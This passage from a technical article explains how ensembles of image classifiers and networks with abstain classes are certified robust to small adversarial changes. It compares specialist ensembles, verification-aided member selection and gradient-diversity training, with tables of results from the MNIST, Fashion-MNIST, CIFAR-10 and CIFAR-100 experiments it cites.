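Half of the ensembles divided the true digits among two, five or ten networks, and the other half divided the wrong answers. Some divisions were arbitrary, such as even and odd digits. Others gave easily confused digits, such as 3 and 5, to the same network.

For the joint certificate, Jonas and Evans merged the members into one network that averages their scores, and ran an existing verifier on it. As explained earlier, certifying this average also proves that the members can't all return the same wrong digit.

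The first experiment used an exact verifier on a pair of very small networks with two and three layers. The verifier solved more than 90% of 100 test images within 240 seconds each, and it certified the networks' average on more images than it certified either network alone. It was too slow for larger networks, so the main experiments used a linear relaxation.

The table shows the results of the single network and the ensembles that divided the true digits, for changes of up to 0.1. The "one robust member" column gives the figures reported for the unanimity rule, which appear to come from that simple test.

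| Networks | Certified: one robust member | Certified: average | Wrong on clean images: unanimity | Wrong on clean images: average | Abstained on clean images: unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for all digits | 72.7% | – | 5.0% | – | – |
| Two, even and odd digits | 74.7% | 75.9% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Two, similar digits together | 77.3% | 78.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Five, digits five apart | 84.1% | 85.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
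| Five, similar digits together | 83.8% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Ten, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.7% |

Joint certification improved on the simple test by only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. This is surprising, because Jonas and Evans had warned that the simple test might substantially underestimate robustness. The gain was probably small because the networks were specialised. The network for threes was certifiably robust on 84.2% of actual threes, so the simple test already succeeded on most of them. Nearly all the improvement over the single network came from letting each member concentrate on a few digits.

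Jonas and Evans certified almost no images with the majority rule because their networks were specialised. At least three of the five networks must be robust at the same image, but usually only one was trained for that digit.

They describe averaging as the less strict of the two tests for unanimity, but it can fail where the simple test succeeds. Suppose one member is robust, but its lead of "3" over "5" falls to 0.1 at some point where another member puts "5" ahead by 4. The simple test succeeds because one member is robust, while the average puts "5" ahead. Running both tests and accepting a proof from either might certify more images than either column shows.

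### What might intersection have gained?

Jonas and Evans report that, of every 1,000 test images given to the ten specialists, about 853 were certified, 48 were classified correctly but not certified, 97 caused an abstention, and one was a 6 that all ten networks classified as a 1. A perfect analysis could therefore have certified at most 48 more images, or 4.8 percentage points. The data don't show how many of those 48 would have been certified by intersecting the labels.

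Jonas and Evans trained one network to resist changes towards odd digits and another to resist changes towards even ones. Together, the two were certifiable on only 35.6% of images, although intersecting labels might have been expected to help more when each network resists different wrong answers. Jonas and Evans suggest the evaluation is biased against such networks because it starts from an image of a given digit and looks for any change that alters the label.

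Another possible reason is that their tests combined the two networks' partial guarantees poorly. The odd-target network was fully robust on only 21.1% of images, but it ruled out every wrong odd digit on 86.5%. Suppose the even-target network did equally well against wrong even digits. Each network would then miss its target on 13.5% of images, so both would meet their targets on at least

100% − 2 × 13.5% = 73%.

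On these images, the intersection would contain only the right digit, and the system could certify it wherever the networks agreed. It might certify about twice as much as Jonas and Evans did with this pair, but no more than they did with their single network.

Dividing the wrong digits into smaller groups looks more promising. A network trained to resist changes towards 1 and 7 met its target on 97.0% of images. The other four pairs of digits have no published results, but if a network for each pair did as well, the five together would leave only the right digit on at least 85% of images. Jonas and Evans released their code, so somebody could test this estimate by recording which digits each network rules out for each image.

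### Choosing networks that seldom fail together

Instead of training specialists, an engineer can train many ordinary networks and keep the ones that share the fewest mistakes. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* tests this approach, with a verifier to find the shared mistakes. It starts from images that all the networks classify correctly. For each pair of networks and each image, the verifier looks for one altered image that both get wrong. The mutual error score of networks i and j is

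ME(i, j) = images near which both can err at once / images tested.

A network's uniqueness score is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other members. If a network can err together with each of the other four members near 10%, 12%, 8% and 14% of the images, respectively, the average is 11% and its uniqueness score is 89%.

The selection program finds a low-scoring member and looks for a replacement outside the ensemble. It makes the swap only if the replacement scores higher alongside the remaining members. Every swap reduces the number of shared errors found on the chosen images, so the process must eventually stop.

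The researchers trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, and arbitrarily divided each set into two groups of five. They measured shared errors near 200 images of zeros and 200 images of coats. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the verifier found an altered image that fooled both networks in a pair.

| Permitted change per pixel | MNIST, group 1 | MNIST, group 2 | Fashion-MNIST, group 1 | Fashion-MNIST, group 2 |
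|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2% | 29% | 28% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 23% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.06 | 87% | 59% | 99% | 99% |

All ten MNIST networks had the same structure and were between 96.29% and 96.57% accurate on clean images. But when the images were changed slightly, shared errors were several times as common in one group as in the other. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which networks to combine. The most accurate network in the first group was also among the most likely to err together with the others.

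When the researchers replaced that member with a more distinctive network from the second group, the ensemble became more robust on 200 randomly chosen test images. Bringing a less distinctive network into the second group made that group less robust. The paper graphs the changes in robust accuracy but doesn't give exact figures. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. On Fashion-MNIST, two successive swaps each improved robustness except in one setting, which the researchers attribute to verifier timeouts.

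On MNIST, measuring shared errors on zeros also improved robustness on other digits. On Fashion-MNIST, however, robustness on coats didn't extend to other kinds of clothing, so the selection images should cover all the classes.

These robustness tests averaged the members' scores, so they don't show how much the swaps would help if all members had to agree. The shared errors also include cases where the two networks give different wrong labels.

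### Why networks share mistakes

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that the attacker has never examined. This is called transfer, and it happens largely because networks trained on the same data learn to rely on similar features. If two networks recognise a 7 by its empty lower left corner, faint marks there may lower the score for "7" in both.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, express this in terms of gradients. A network's gradient gives the direction in which changing the image raises a score fastest, and its length shows how fast the score rises. Suppose k networks each have a gradient of length l for their winning score, and any two of these gradients meet at an angle φ. To lower all k winning scores by δ, an attacker needs a change of length at least

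δ√k / ( l √(1 + (k − 1) cos φ) ).

If two networks have identical gradients, the attacker needs a change of length δ/l, the same as for one network. The change must be 1.41 times as long if the gradients are perpendicular, and twice as long if they meet at 120 degrees. The formula is approximate because it treats each score as a linear function of the image, and it is less accurate for larger changes.

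When classifiers share a weakness, their sets of possible labels often all contain the same wrong label. If faint marks make every network classify a 7 as a 1, then "1" is in every set, and more precise analysis cannot remove it.

Different gradients don't necessarily fix this. They may stop an attacker from fooling two networks with the same small change, but if each network can return "dog" for a different small change, both sets still contain "dog". Such a case needs further work, such as a joint query. Plain intersection benefits more from training different networks to resist different wrong labels, as Jonas and Evans do with their column-based tables.

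### Does training for diversity help?

Dabouei and colleagues train their networks together and add two penalties to the usual objective. One makes the networks' gradients point in different directions, and the other makes them equal in length, because an attacker could otherwise change the average by concentrating on the most sensitive network.

The tests used CIFAR-100 images and three attacks that changed each value by up to 0.01 of its range. Three networks with ordinary training classified between 10.3% and 11.7% of the attacked images correctly. An earlier method, which makes networks spread their scores differently over the wrong labels, reached between 13.6% and 18.9%. The method's gradient penalties raised accuracy to between 24.2% and 29.2%. The error on clean images increased slightly, from 30.72% to 31.05%.

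The attacks took only ten steps each, so stronger ones might have succeeded more often. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, attacks missed many shared errors, which is another reason not to treat accuracy under attack as proof of diversity.

The certified gains that Yang and colleagues reported, described earlier, are better evidence that diversity training helps, while the 2026 results for CEAR are mixed. Both systems certify the members' combined output, so neither result shows whether diversity training makes the members' possible-answer sets overlap less.

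### The costs of agreement

Requiring the ten specialists of Jonas and Evans to agree unanimously made errors rare but also reduced the number of correct answers. Under this rule, they classified about 90.2% of clean images correctly and 0.1% incorrectly. Averaging the same ten networks gave 98.5% correct and 1.5% incorrect, while a single network classified 95.0% correctly.

Dabouei and colleagues consider it impractical for an ensemble to reject every input on which its members disagree. Their mathematical analysis starts with an ensemble that does this, but they then turn to ensembles that an attacker can defeat by fooling only some of the members. Abstaining on about ten per cent of inputs may still suit a system that can refer difficult cases to a person.

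Attackers can make abstention much more common, because they need to change only one member's label. In Jonas and Evans's small experiment with exact verification, the two networks had robust accuracies of only 23% and 28% when each pixel could change by 0.02. The pair could therefore be guaranteed to keep giving the right answer on at most 23% of images, however well it was certified against joint mistakes. The certified figures for the larger ensembles don't show this weakness, because they count a forced abstention as a success for the defence.

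Verification also takes time. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* reports 12,000 pairwise queries on MNIST for one group of five networks. Its tables show that 304 of them reached the two-hour limit, using 608 hours of computing in total, while the others typically took a few seconds. Finding each member's label set separately avoids these joint queries, but neither this paper nor Jonas and Evans measures how long that takes for a whole ensemble.

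### One network that can abstain

A single network can also learn to abstain if it has an extra output class for suspicious inputs. The network abstains whenever this class has the highest score. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to several abstain classes.

The guarantee resembles the one for unanimity, since the network must return either the right label or an abstain class throughout the neighbourhood. To prove it, a verifier shows for every wrong label c that the right label or some abstain class outscores c at each point, though which class does so may vary between points. It can show this by finding a weighted average of these classes' leads over c that stays positive throughout the neighbourhood, because at least one lead must be positive wherever the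 average is. The joint certificate of Jonas and Evans uses the same reasoning, but averages over networks instead of classes.

Several abstain classes can cover different kinds of altered input. Baharlouei and colleagues give an example with ordinary inputs near 0 on a line and suspicious ones near −10 and 10. A simple linear classifier with one abstain class can separate the ordinary inputs from only one suspicious group, and it is wrong about 34% of the time. Adding a second abstain class can bring the error rate below 10%.

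The abstain classes often learned to catch the same inputs. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a network with ten abstain classes did worse than a network with one. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by adding a training penalty when any abstain class was used too little. Similarly, adding members to an ensemble brings little benefit when they share the same weaknesses.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two sizes of change. "Verified" means that a network is proven to give the right answer or, if it has an abstain class, to either give the right answer or abstain.

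| Network | 8/255: clean accuracy | 8/255: verified | 16/255: clean accuracy | 16/255: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, interval training | 49.49% | 31.56% | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| No abstain class, intervals and linear bounds | 45.98% | 33.06% | 33.94% | 23.20% |
| One abstain class | 44.40% | 36.37% | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| Several abstain classes, interval verifier | 43.28% | 38.55% | 33.75% | 35.43% |
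| Several abstain classes, β-CROWN verifier | 43.28% | 42.45% | 33.75% | 37.19% |

The two bottom rows describe the same networks, so the difference between them comes entirely from the verifier. For the larger changes, the verified share is higher than the clean accuracy, which is possible only because abstention counts as success. The network must abstain on at least 3.44% of the unaltered images. The improvement over networks without an abstain class therefore partly reflects the easier standard.

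Abstain classes can also reduce accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, a network with several abstain classes had a clean error of 4.97%, compared with 2.27% for a network trained with intervals and no abstain class. Attacks succeeded on 3.91% of images for the first network and 6.68% for the second.

These figures can't be compared directly with those for the unanimous ensembles of Jonas and Evans, who tested smaller changes on MNIST. A network with abstain classes needs only one run for each input, but it requires special training from the start, whereas the unanimity rule can combine existing classifiers.
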